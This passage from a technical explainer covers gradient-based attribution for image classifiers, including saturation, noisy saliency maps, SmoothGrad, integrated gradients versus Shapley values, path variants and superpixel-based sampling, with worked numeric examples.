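Even partial saturation can distort a score. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth function 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034, so input times gradient would give about 3% of the actual change.

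Class probabilities also saturate. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p) is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99. This shrinks every pixel's derivative by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels doesn't change. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can push the derivatives for the features with the most evidence to near zero without shrinking those for weaker features. Integrated gradients address this by averaging derivatives along a path from the baseline to the image.

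### Why gradient maps look noisy

Saliency maps of photographs often consist of scattered bright dots, with neighbouring pixels getting very different scores. One cause of this scatter is the kink in each ReLU, where the derivative jumps between 0 and 1. If the third pixel in the example had a brightness of 0.69 instead of 0.5, raising it to 0.71, about five steps on the usual 0–255 scale, would switch unit C on.

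| | x₃ = 0.69 | x₃ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| Derivative for x₁ | 4 | −4 |
| Derivative for x₂ | 9 | 13 |
| Derivative for x₃ | −1 | 7 |

The score barely changes, but one derivative changes sign and the third pixel's saliency rises from 1 to 7. An image classifier can have millions of such switches. In very deep networks, the derivatives can resemble random noise. Sarpong and Commey say this effect, called gradient shattering, grows with depth.

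ReLU has no derivative at a kink, so the software has to assign one. The assigned value can break the chain rule. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t everywhere, so its derivative is 1, but software that uses 0 for the derivative of ReLU at zero will return 0 at t = 0. Gasnikov and colleagues discuss consistent ways to assign these values. This is a minor problem for attribution because inputs are often close to a kink but rarely exactly on it.

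Convolutional networks add a more regular kind of noise when they shrink an image between layers. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. If the block contains 5, 4, 1 and 2, the backward pass sends the whole derivative to the position of the 5 and nothing to the 4, which was nearly as large. Average pooling would send a quarter of it to each position.

Striding, which moves a filter more than one position at a time, produces a similar pattern. A filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every other pixel twice and the rest once. Even with identical weights everywhere, the pixels' derivatives would alternate between 1 and 2.

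*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured this noise by splitting attribution maps into low and high spatial frequencies, which correspond to coarse and fine patterns. Averaged over 1,000 images, gradient maps had more high-frequency power than maps from sampling methods. When the researchers followed the gradient back through a ResNet50, high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly changed the trend. This suggests that the architecture, rather than anything the network learned, is a major source of the fine pattern.

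### Filtering out the fine pattern

As a remedy, Muzellec and colleagues propose FORGrad, which removes the high frequencies from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. The best cut-off depends on the network and the method, so they try a range of cut-offs on 1,280 images and keep the one with the highest faithfulness, which they define as the insertion area minus the deletion area. They then test it on 1,280 other images.

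On ResNet50, filtering raised the faithfulness of saliency from 0.18 to 0.28 and of input-times-gradient from 0.20 to 0.26. It increased the time to compute 100 saliency maps from 0.78 to 0.89 seconds. Filtering the gradient worked better than filtering the finished map.

Some gain was likely, since the researchers chose the cut-off to maximise this measure. A second measure, how closely the scores of randomly hidden sets of pixels match the resulting drop in output, hardly changed (from 0.40 to 0.39 for saliency). Muzellec and colleagues argue that this second measure is biased towards high frequencies, and show that random maps with more fine detail score higher on it. But a third measure, the difference between the maps for an image and a slightly noisy copy, fell from 0.67 to 0.53, an improvement, although the researchers had not used it to choose the cut-off.

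They also tested whether the discarded fine detail helps predict the classifier's behaviour. They used the gradient to estimate the score after a small change to the image. The filtered gradient was almost as accurate as the full one, and more accurate than a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise. The fine detail therefore seems to contribute little even to predicting the effect of small changes, which is what derivatives are meant for.

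However, filtering reduces the map's resolution. In one example, the best cut-off was 10, on a scale where 224 leaves the gradient unfiltered. Such a map still has 50,176 scores, but at most a few hundred independent numbers determine them, about as many as a vision transformer has patches. Filtering also helped less with a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling layers. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that a different mechanism may produce the noise in that model.

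### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed another remedy in *SmoothGrad* (2017). It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map g for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The same averaging works with any gradient method. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the inventors found that the maps were sharpest when the noise's standard deviation σ was about 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

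Suppose we make many copies of the three-pixel example and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the third pixel in each. Unit C is on in some copies and off in others. The average derivative for x₃ is 2.7 when the pixel's original brightness is 0.69 and 3.3 when it is 0.71. Without averaging, the derivative jumped from −1 to 7.

Averaging the derivatives before taking absolute values can give a different score from taking absolute values first, as the saliency formula does. The derivative for x₁ is 4 in some copies and −4 in the others, so its average is close to zero, while the average of its absolute values is 4. The first score measures the average direction of the pixel's effect and the second measures its average strength. A user who sees only the heatmap cannot tell which one the software computed.

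Unlike plain saliency, SmoothGrad uses random sampling, but the number of backward passes depends on n and not on d, because each pass returns a new derivative for every pixel. Fifty copies take 50 gradients, which require roughly as much arithmetic as 100 to 150 model evaluations. Permutation sampling needs 50,177 evaluations for one order of the pixels. In the timings by Muzellec and colleagues, SmoothGrad took 46.6 seconds for 100 images, about 60 times as long as plain saliency.

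The sampling error still falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of copies. Reducing the error to 10% takes 400 copies if a pixel's derivative typically varies by twice its average from copy to copy, and 10,000 if it varies by ten times its average. A map from 50 copies may therefore contain substantial sampling error, and repeating the calculation with different noise is an easy way to see how much.

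As the number of copies grows, the average gradient approaches the gradient of a blurred classifier, whose output at each image is the original classifier's average output over noisy versions of that image. More noise makes the map more stable, but the map then describes the classifier's behaviour over a wider range of images around the input. Averaging over noisy copies does not necessarily fix saturation. In the wool example, where x = 2 and the output is flat above 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would bring x below 1 in fewer than one copy in a million, so the estimated derivative would almost always remain zero.

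The noise also creates inputs that no camera could produce. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, the pixel ends up brighter than white in 37% of copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, puts its share at up to 12.62%, and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce it. Masking also creates unrealistic images, but SmoothGrad's usually stay much closer to the original.

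### Randomising the network

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested whether gradient maps describe the classifier at all. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced two tests they called sanity checks. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels. A map that looks the same after either change cannot depend much on what the classifier learned.

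According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of the results, saliency, input times gradient and SmoothGrad passed both checks. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, which alter the rule for ReLUs, failed the weight test. DeconvNet blocks only negative derivatives at each ReLU, whether or not the unit was on. In the original three-pixel example, it would pass on the derivative of unit C, which was off, and return −4, 13 and 7 instead of 4, 9 and −1. Guided backpropagation blocks a derivative if it is negative or if the unit was off. Its maps can look cleaner than saliency maps even though it failed the weight test, so judging maps by eye is risky.

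Sarpong and Commey regard the checks as necessary but not sufficient. A method that produced a new random map for every set of weights would pass. Noise can also help a method pass, because two noisy maps are unlikely to resemble each other. Sarpong and Commey also stress that the outcome depends on the software, the architecture and the dataset, so one pass doesn't show that a method will always pass. The result can also be unclear, as with input times gradient, where the map must change with the weights but every black pixel keeps its score of zero.

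Muzellec and colleagues repeated the weight randomisation test on ResNet50 with filtered gradients, and the same methods passed and failed as before. Guided backpropagation nevertheless had higher faithfulness than saliency on that network before any filtering (0.31 compared with 0.18). A high score on insertion and deletion evidently does not guarantee that a method passes the randomisation test, nor does passing guarantee a high score.

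There is less evidence on newer networks. For most gradient methods, Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still relies on the results from 2018, which predate vision transformers. Transformers have no max-pooling and usually use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so a method that passed or failed a test on an older convolutional network may not get the same result on a transformer.

### Shifting the input by a constant

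Kindermans and colleagues proposed a different test, which compares two networks that perform the same calculation on differently coded images. Suppose a second version of the three-pixel network uses a brightness scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The pixels become 0.3, −0.3 and 0, and adding biases of 1, 1.5 and 0.5 to units A, B and C compensates for the shift, so every hidden value and score stays the same. Nielsen and colleagues list, among their requirements for an attribution method, that such a shift should not change the attribution.

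| Pixel | Derivative, both networks | Input × gradient, original | Input × gradient, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| x₂ | 9 | 1.8 | −2.7 |
| x₃ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

Saliency passes because the derivatives are identical, but input times gradient fails, and the second pixel's score changes sign. This matters in practice because many image classifiers subtract the dataset's mean colour before the first layer. The map can change depending on whether the software multiplies the gradient by the pixel values from before or after this subtraction.

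The usual reply is that the failure comes from an unstated baseline. Zero means black in the original network and mid-grey in the shifted one, so the two columns compare the input with different baselines. If black is the baseline in both networks, its value is −0.5 in the shifted one, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is again 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and the attributions match. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only if a researcher fails to state it or presents the result as independent of the baseline. That seems right, but it means that input times gradient needs a stated baseline just as a Shapley value does, even though its formula appears to have none.

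### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for changes to an image that were too small to notice and altered the attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Dombrowski and colleagues steered the map towards a target they chose. Sarpong and Commey treat it as well documented that such manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction.

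The three-pixel network shows how this is possible. Changing one pixel from 0.69 to 0.71 moved the score by 0.06 and changed all three derivatives. An attacker can adjust thousands of pixels in a photograph at once, choosing changes that switch the most useful units but whose effects on the score cancel out.

Both sets of derivatives in the example are exact, including those in the manipulated map, and each correctly predicts the effect of a sufficiently small further change. The attack shows how small the region is in which a gradient map holds. Even an exact map that stops holding after a change of five grey levels is of little use to someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph led to "sheep".

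Several remedies enlarge this region. SmoothGrad does so by averaging, and Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that smoothing an attribution makes it less sensitive to small input changes. Under certain conditions, smoothing does this without making the attribution worse at predicting the effect of perturbations. Another approach replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve while computing the map. With a softplus curve of steepness 10, the derivative for the third pixel rises from about 2.6 to 3.4 between 0.69 and 0.71, instead of jumping from −1 to 7. The map then describes a slightly different network. With either remedy, an attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target the smoothed map.

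In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) instead try to recover the original map. Their method finds the patterns of activity in an intermediate layer that matter most for the prediction, then splits the attribution into the part that passes through those patterns and a remainder. For manipulated images, this can separate the original explanation from the component the attacker added.

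Accidental changes to an image are a more common concern than deliberate ones, and gradient methods are not clearly worse than sampling at handling them. Muzellec and colleagues compared maps for noisy copies of images, using a score that is lower when the map is more stable. On ResNet50, plain saliency scored 0.67, occlusion 0.60, RISE 0.55 and SmoothGrad 0.22. RISE's random masks may account for part of its score, since they would make two maps differ even for the same image, but occlusion has no randomness of its own.

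## How integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging gradients over faded copies of the image instead of relying on the gradient at the image itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline image x′, usually black, and move in a straight line to the photograph x. With a black baseline, the halfway point is the photograph at half brightness. A pixel's attribution is its total change along the line times its average derivative:

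$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the earlier wool example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 units gives the wool an attribution of 1, whereas plain saliency gave it 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the formula from axioms because they saw no way to tell what caused a poor score in any empirical test they considered. The cause could be the attribution method, a badly behaved network or an altered image that looked unnatural.

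### Completeness and the algorithm

Let g(α) be the class score a fraction α of the way along the line. The chain rule gives its derivative, and integrating that derivative gives completeness:

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=g(1)-g(0)=f(x)-f(x')$$

Isolated kinks, such as those of ReLUs, do not affect the result. In practice, a sum over K points replaces the integral:

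1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps K.
2. For k = 1, …, K, make the faded image x′ + (k/K)(x − x′).
3. Compute the gradient of the class score at each faded image.
4. Average the K gradients pixel by pixel, and multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with f(x) − f(x′).

The three-pixel network from the previous section shows how the sum converges. Its score is 4.5 for the image and 16 for an all-white baseline, so the attributions should total −11.5. Unit C is on at the baseline and switches off 71% of the way to the image.

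| Steps K | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −7.20 | 0.50 | −7.50 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.00 | −8.80 | −1.50 | −10.30 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.32 | −9.44 | −2.30 | −11.42 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.34 | −9.47 | −2.34 | −11.48 | 0.2% |
| Exact | 0.34 | −9.49 | −2.36 | −11.50 | 0 |

A single step gives two of the three pixels the wrong sign.

The computation takes K gradients, however many pixels the image has. Each gradient takes longer to compute for a larger image, but the K needed depends on how much the gradient changes along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network. Even 300 gradients take far less arithmetic than evaluating one ordering of the pixels in permutation sampling.

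In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) treated each of the 150,528 colour values in an image as a feature. On ResNet50, computing one gradient took 0.02 seconds, while evaluating one order of the features took 696 seconds. At 0.02 seconds per gradient, 256 steps of integrated gradients would take about five seconds.

### What the completeness gap can detect

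The comparison in step 5 needs no reference attribution. A large gap proves that K is too small, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend increasing K until the gap closes. A small gap suggests that K is large enough but doesn't prove it, because errors in different pixels can cancel.

Suppose a score equals the amount of wool in the left half of a photograph minus the amount in the right half, with each half's contribution levelling off at 1. If the photograph has 2 units of wool in each half, the exact attributions are 1 for the left and −1 for the right. With K = 1, the method takes the gradient only at the photograph itself, where both derivatives are zero, so both attributions are 0. Their sum matches the correct total of 0, so the gap is zero even though both attributions are wrong.

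The usual 5% tolerance is also loose for individual pixels. It equals the combined score of about 2,500 average pixels out of 50,176. We can't tell from the gap whether the error is spread across all the pixels or mostly concentrated in a few hundred.

The check also cannot show that the baseline is sensible or that the map is faithful, since completeness holds for every baseline. With a black baseline, the three-pixel network has no gap even at K = 1. It has no biases, so fading the image scales all its weighted sums by the same factor, no unit switches on or off, and the gradient stays constant. Integrated gradients therefore equals input times gradient, which ranked these pixels in the opposite order to the Shapley values.

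### The Shapley value as an integral

The Shapley value is also an integral of derivatives. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended the value function from coalitions to probabilities. If each feature i is visible independently with probability pᵢ, the expected score is

$$F(p_1,\dots,p_d)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i)$$

The Shapley value of feature i is the integral of F's derivative along the diagonal, where all the probabilities are equal:

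$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

According to *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this derivative is the expected marginal contribution of feature i when every other feature is visible with probability t. Each coalition S of the other features then has probability t^|S|(1 − t)^(d−1−|S|). Integrating this probability over t from 0 to 1 gives |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!, the weight of S in the original Shapley formula.

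Integrated gradients follows the same diagonal with a different function. Let G(p₁, …, p_d) be the class score when each feature i has moved a fraction pᵢ of the way from the baseline to its value in the image. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

F and G are equal when every pᵢ is 0 or 1, so that each feature is either hidden or fully visible, but otherwise they can differ. At t = 0.5 with a black baseline, F is the average score of all the images in which each pixel is either black or intact, while G is the score of a single image, the original at half brightness. The derivatives of G therefore take less time to compute. One gradient computation gives all d of them, whereas each derivative of F is an average over 2^(d−1) coalitions, so one has to estimate it by sampling coalitions.

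The connection goes back to Aumann and Shapley, who in 1974 extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. When very many players enter in random order, those who have entered at any point are a nearly representative sample of all players. The order therefore stays close to the diagonal, the path along which every group of players enters in equal proportion. Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to attribution by dividing each feature's change into m small steps and treating each step as a separate player. If the model is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradients attribution as m grows.

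### An example where the two disagree

Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. It could represent a classifier whose score is limited by the weaker of two pieces of evidence, such as a sheep's head and its fleece.

Along the straight line, the features are t and 3t. The smaller is always x₁, so the derivatives are 1 and 0, and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). For the Shapley value, either feature alone gives a score of 0, and both together give 1. Whichever feature is added second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5). On the diagonal, G is t and F is t², the probability that both features are visible.

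If each feature enters in two equal steps instead of one, the steps have six equally likely orders, and the Shapley values become 0.67 and 0.33. With more, smaller steps, the values approach 1 and 0.

The two answers differ because the methods measure different quantities. More steps would leave integrated gradients at (1, 0), and averaging over both orders already gives exactly (0.5, 0.5). Integrated gradients credits the feature that limits the score as the image fades in, while the Shapley value credits both features because removing either would wipe out the score. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result "somewhat subjective". The difference between an integrated gradients map and a Shapley map therefore measures one method's error only if one has decided beforehand that the other method's map is the quantity of interest.

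The axioms do not settle the choice of path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to interchangeable features with equal values. But the Shapley value also meets this requirement, by averaging over many paths that each switch the features on one at a time. Sarpong and Commey note that the uniqueness proofs for integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

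Sundararajan and Najmi use further axioms to distinguish integrated gradients from Shapley values. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which means that if a function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

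The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature cannot lower its attribution. Integrated gradients can violate this. In the min example, raising x₁ from 1 to 4 raises the score from 1 to 3 and makes x₂ the smaller feature. The integrated gradients attributions change from (1, 0) to (0, 3), so the attribution of x₁ falls to zero even though raising x₁ increased the score. The Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

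### When the two agree

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, showed that the two methods agree for every baseline and input exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. A multilinear function, such as x₁x₂, is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. An additively separable function is a sum of functions of single features, each of which can have any shape.

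In one example, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the product of quantity, price and exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the end point gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

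Image classifiers are generally outside this class because they combine pixels before applying a ReLU or another non-linear function. The two maps might still be close for a particular image, so Schut and colleagues measured the difference on 40 clothing images of 784 pixels each. They estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 orders and divided the squared difference between the two maps by the squared size of the Shapley map. Integrated gradients scored above 1.1, so it was further from the Shapley values than a map of zeros, which would score 1.

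Their own method falls between the two. It reveals the features in large groups, in random order, and uses gradients as it fades each group in. With eight groups, each order takes eight gradients, or 0.23 seconds on ResNet50. On the clothing images, eight groups closely approximated the Shapley values over 10,000 orders. The researchers could not repeat this comparison with ResNet50 because computing a reference from 10,000 full orders would take about 80 days. The intermediate images also mix intact and baseline pixels, so they can cause the same reactions to masks as other sampling methods.

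### Baselines, flat stretches and faded images

Any pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, as the black bird's pixels did in the crow example. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline that carries no signal and has a class score near zero, but many images fit that description. In the three-pixel network, x₂ gets an attribution of 1.8 with a black baseline and −9.49 with a white one.

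Schut and colleagues computed attribution maps for one photograph of a toucan using five baselines: black, white, the dataset mean, random noise and a blurred copy. ResNet50 gave each baseline a probability below 0.5% of being a toucan, yet the five maps looked different. They also pointed out that a softmax classifier's probabilities always sum to one, so no baseline can be neutral for every class.

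The choice of baseline also affects the deletion test. Over about 1,000 photographs, integrated gradients with a black baseline had an area under the deletion curve of 0.031 when the test filled deleted pixels with black and 0.146 when it filled them with blur (lower is better). A good deletion score can therefore come partly from using the same fill for the baseline and the test.

Another problem is that the class probability often rises quickly near the baseline and then stays flat for most of the line. Henry, Ruget and colleagues argue in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* that the gradients from this flat stretch add noise. Where the score does not change, the pixels' contributions must sum to zero, but individual contributions can be large and of opposite sign, so they can distort the map without affecting completeness.

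Gradients from the flat part of the path still carry some information. For one ladybird photograph, Henry and colleagues revealed pixels in order of attribution and measured the area under the probability curve. The area was 0.92 using gradients from the steep part of their own method's path, 0.69 using those from the flat part, and 0.42 when pixels were revealed in random order.

The faded images may also be unfamiliar to the classifier. Sundararajan and Najmi consider them more realistic than the mixtures of black and intact pixels used for Shapley values, since they differ from the photograph only in intensity. This argument is weaker for a noise baseline, where the intermediate images are photographs overlaid with noise. Kim and colleagues add that the straight path introduces fine texture as fast as large shapes, and networks can react erratically to fine texture.

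### GradientSHAP

Instead of relying on one baseline, GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn at random, usually from the training images. The method is also known as expected gradients, the name that Erion and colleagues gave it in 2021. If D is the distribution of baselines, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

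Each sample draws one baseline and one random position α on the line from that baseline to the input, and computes one gradient there, so no baseline needs a full integral. N samples require N gradients, and N does not have to grow with the number of pixels. The error shrinks as 1/√N.

Suppose half the baselines for the crow photograph are black and half are white. The bird's attribution is 0 with a black baseline and 10 with a white one, so its average is 5. The sky's attribution is 8 with a black baseline and −2 with a white one, so its average is 3. The two averages add up to 8, which equals the image's score minus the average baseline score, as completeness requires. Reducing the typical error in the bird's average to 10% takes 100 sampled baselines.

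Completeness holds exactly only for the average over all possible samples. A gap in a finite run can come from too few baselines or too few positions on the line, and the total is not enough to tell which. A gap of zero doesn't show that the individual scores are reliable either. In the crow example, every sample totals exactly 8, even though the bird's score in each one is either 0 or 10.

Averaging over baselines makes it unlikely that a pixel matches all of them, so the black bird can now receive some attribution. However, the intermediate images are blends of two images, such as a sheep and a motorway. Despite its name, GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values only under the same condition as integrated gradients. Otherwise, it estimates an average of Aumann–Shapley values.

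### Changing the path

Completeness holds for any smooth path γ from the baseline to the image, if each pixel's attribution is

$$A_i(\gamma)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial\gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Researchers have used this freedom to look for less noisy paths. Guided integrated gradients, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes only the pixels with the smallest derivatives at each step, to avoid regions where the gradient is erratic. Each step depends on the gradient computed just before it, so the steps have to run in sequence, while ordinary integrated gradients can process its faded images in parallel.

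The guided path still runs from the baseline to the image, so the method still satisfies completeness. It may not satisfy linearity, because the path depends on the network's gradients. If a network is the sum of two others, its path can differ from theirs, and its attribution map may not equal the sum of their maps.

Spectral integrated gradients, the method of Kim and colleagues, introduces large shapes before fine detail. It treats the difference between image and baseline as a table of numbers and decomposes it into simple patterns, each the product of a row profile and a column profile. The strongest patterns enter first. The researchers compared ten methods on three datasets, measuring insertion area minus deletion area, where higher is better. On ImageNet, with 200 steps, the results included:

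| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path scored best in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network, and scored higher than the straight line in all nine. It took 1.21 seconds per image, 16% longer than the straight line. The guided path scored below the straight line in three combinations.

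Schut and colleagues' deletion tests suggest that the guided method's performance depends on how it is implemented. The original paper's version did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on two of three networks, while a later software version with different settings did better on all three. Adding SmoothGrad's noise averaging to the straight-line method also helped on all three. It reduced the deletion area on ResNet50 from 0.060 to 0.033 but required 25 times as many gradients.

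The spectral path depends on the image and baseline but not on the network, so it keeps linearity as well as completeness. It loses the original symmetry property. For example, if a two-by-two image has pixel brightnesses of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the baseline is black, and the patterns enter strictly one after the other, the first pattern brings the pixels to 1.17, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.45. For a score equal to the product of the top two pixels, ordinary integrated gradients gives 0.5 to each, while this path gives 0.28 to the first and 0.72 to the second, even though the two pixels are interchangeable.

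The last pixel is black in both images but brightens and then darkens along the path, so it can get a nonzero attribution. The published settings let the patterns overlap, which reduces these effects but doesn't eliminate them. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry, which is that if rotating or reflecting an image never changes the network's score, the map rotates or reflects with the image.

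Henry and colleagues' self-guided method, SIGMA, uses no baseline. It starts from the photograph, tries small random changes to all the pixels at once, and moves in whichever direction lowers the class probability. At each step it computes a gradient map and rescales the map so its values add up to the drop in probability. It stops when the probability falls below 1%, and the researchers average the result over seven such paths.

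This rescaling guarantees SIGMA's completeness at any step size, so completeness cannot be used to check accuracy. The attributions sum to the drop in probability along the path rather than a difference from a chosen baseline. The formula also leaves out how far each pixel moved. If two pixels have derivatives of 4 and −5 and the probability falls by 0.1, rescaling gives them attributions of −0.4 and 0.5, reversing both signs.

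The path usually ends at a noisy photograph that people still recognise but the network does not. The attributions therefore describe how the network's confidence collapses under noise, rather than how it changes when evidence disappears.

SIGMA outperformed integrated gradients on some tests but not others. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, its area under the probability curve was 0.60 on ResNet50, compared with 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.58 for the guided version. On a vision transformer, integrated gradients scored slightly higher, at 0.76 to SIGMA's 0.75. In X-ray images of baggage, SIGMA's highest-scoring pixel fell on the prohibited item 58% of the time, compared with 23% for integrated gradients. In lung scans, it fell on the radiologist-marked nodule 58% of the time, compared with 94% for integrated gradients.

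## Grouping pixels to make sampling affordable

Sampling takes fewer evaluations when an image has fewer features, so practical Shapley explanations score tens or hundreds of regions instead of pixels. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, used 256 tiles in their ResNet50 test. Dividing a 224 by 224 image into 80 superpixels puts about 627 pixels in each feature and changes the count as follows:

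| | 50,176 pixels | 80 superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for one order | 50,177 | 81 |
| Evaluations for 100 orders | 5.0 million | 8,100 |
| Time for 100 orders at 1 ms | 84 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Evaluations for 100d orders | 2.5 × 10^11 | 648,000 |
| Time for 100d orders at 1 ms | 8 years | 11 minutes |

The last two rows use the d² bound for a 10% error. Grouping pixels also makes KernelSHAP's default budget more useful, since it allows 2,208 evaluations for 80 superpixels, or about 28 per feature, compared with two per feature for single pixels. An exact calculation is still impossible with 80 superpixels.

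### What the segmentation decides

All pixels in a region get the same score, so the map can no longer show differences within it. The algorithm that draws the regions groups pixels by colour and position without running the classifier, so a region can combine pixels that have very different effects on the classifier's output.

Suppose the head covers 10% of the sheep photograph, the body 30% and the grass 60%. One segmentation joins the head and body, while another joins the body and grass, perhaps because the fleece and dry grass have similar colours. The table uses the same class scores as before and spreads each region's Shapley value evenly over its pixels.

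| Regions | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| head with body, grass | 2.1 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| head, body with grass | 5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Every row uses the same classifier and photograph and sums to 9, but the grass contributes almost nothing in the first two rows and twice as much as the body in the third.

In this example, a merged region's value equals the sum of its parts' values, so only the division within the region is wrong. This equality fails when three or more features interact. Suppose the classifier's score is 12 when the head, body and legs are all visible and 0 otherwise. Each part then gets a value of 4. If the body and legs are merged, the two remaining regions get 6 each, so the head's value rises from 4 to 6 although its boundary has not changed.

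Hasić's *Towards Explainable Image Classification* compares superpixels from two standard algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, using the same sampled Shapley method. Quickshift gave a larger area under the insertion curve, a measure of faithfulness, on all four networks, including 0.818 against 0.768 on a vision transformer and 0.616 against 0.554 on ResNet-18. Hasić does not report how many regions each algorithm produced, so the difference may come from the regions' size as well as their shape.

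Hasić also describes a method that needs only two evaluations per region. It takes its regions from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects. For each region, it adds the rise in output when the region is shown alone to the drop when it is removed from the full image. For the head, body and grass, this gives 10, 7 and 1, twice their Shapley values. This factor of two holds for any value function whose interactions involve at most two regions, but not when three or more regions interact.

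### Splitting only where the score is high

Hierarchical methods do not fix the regions in advance. They score a few large parts of the image, then subdivide the parts whose scores warrant it. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, introduced a method of this kind called h-Shap:

1. Cut the image into four quadrants.
2. Run the classifier on all 16 combinations of visible quadrants, and compute the four exact Shapley values.
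3. Discard every quadrant whose value does not exceed a tolerance τ.
4. Cut each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, hiding everything outside that quadrant.
5. Stop at a minimum size s. Give all the surviving parts the same score and the rest of the image zero.

For an image of n pixels, k of them relevant, a search down to single pixels takes at most 16k log₄ n evaluations. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has ten levels, so each relevant pixel takes at most 160 evaluations. Stopping at squares of 32 by 32 pixels reduces this to five levels and at most 80 evaluations per relevant square. At 21 ms per evaluation, an image with one such square would take up to 1.7 seconds. Doubling the image's side adds one level, or at most 16 evaluations per relevant square.

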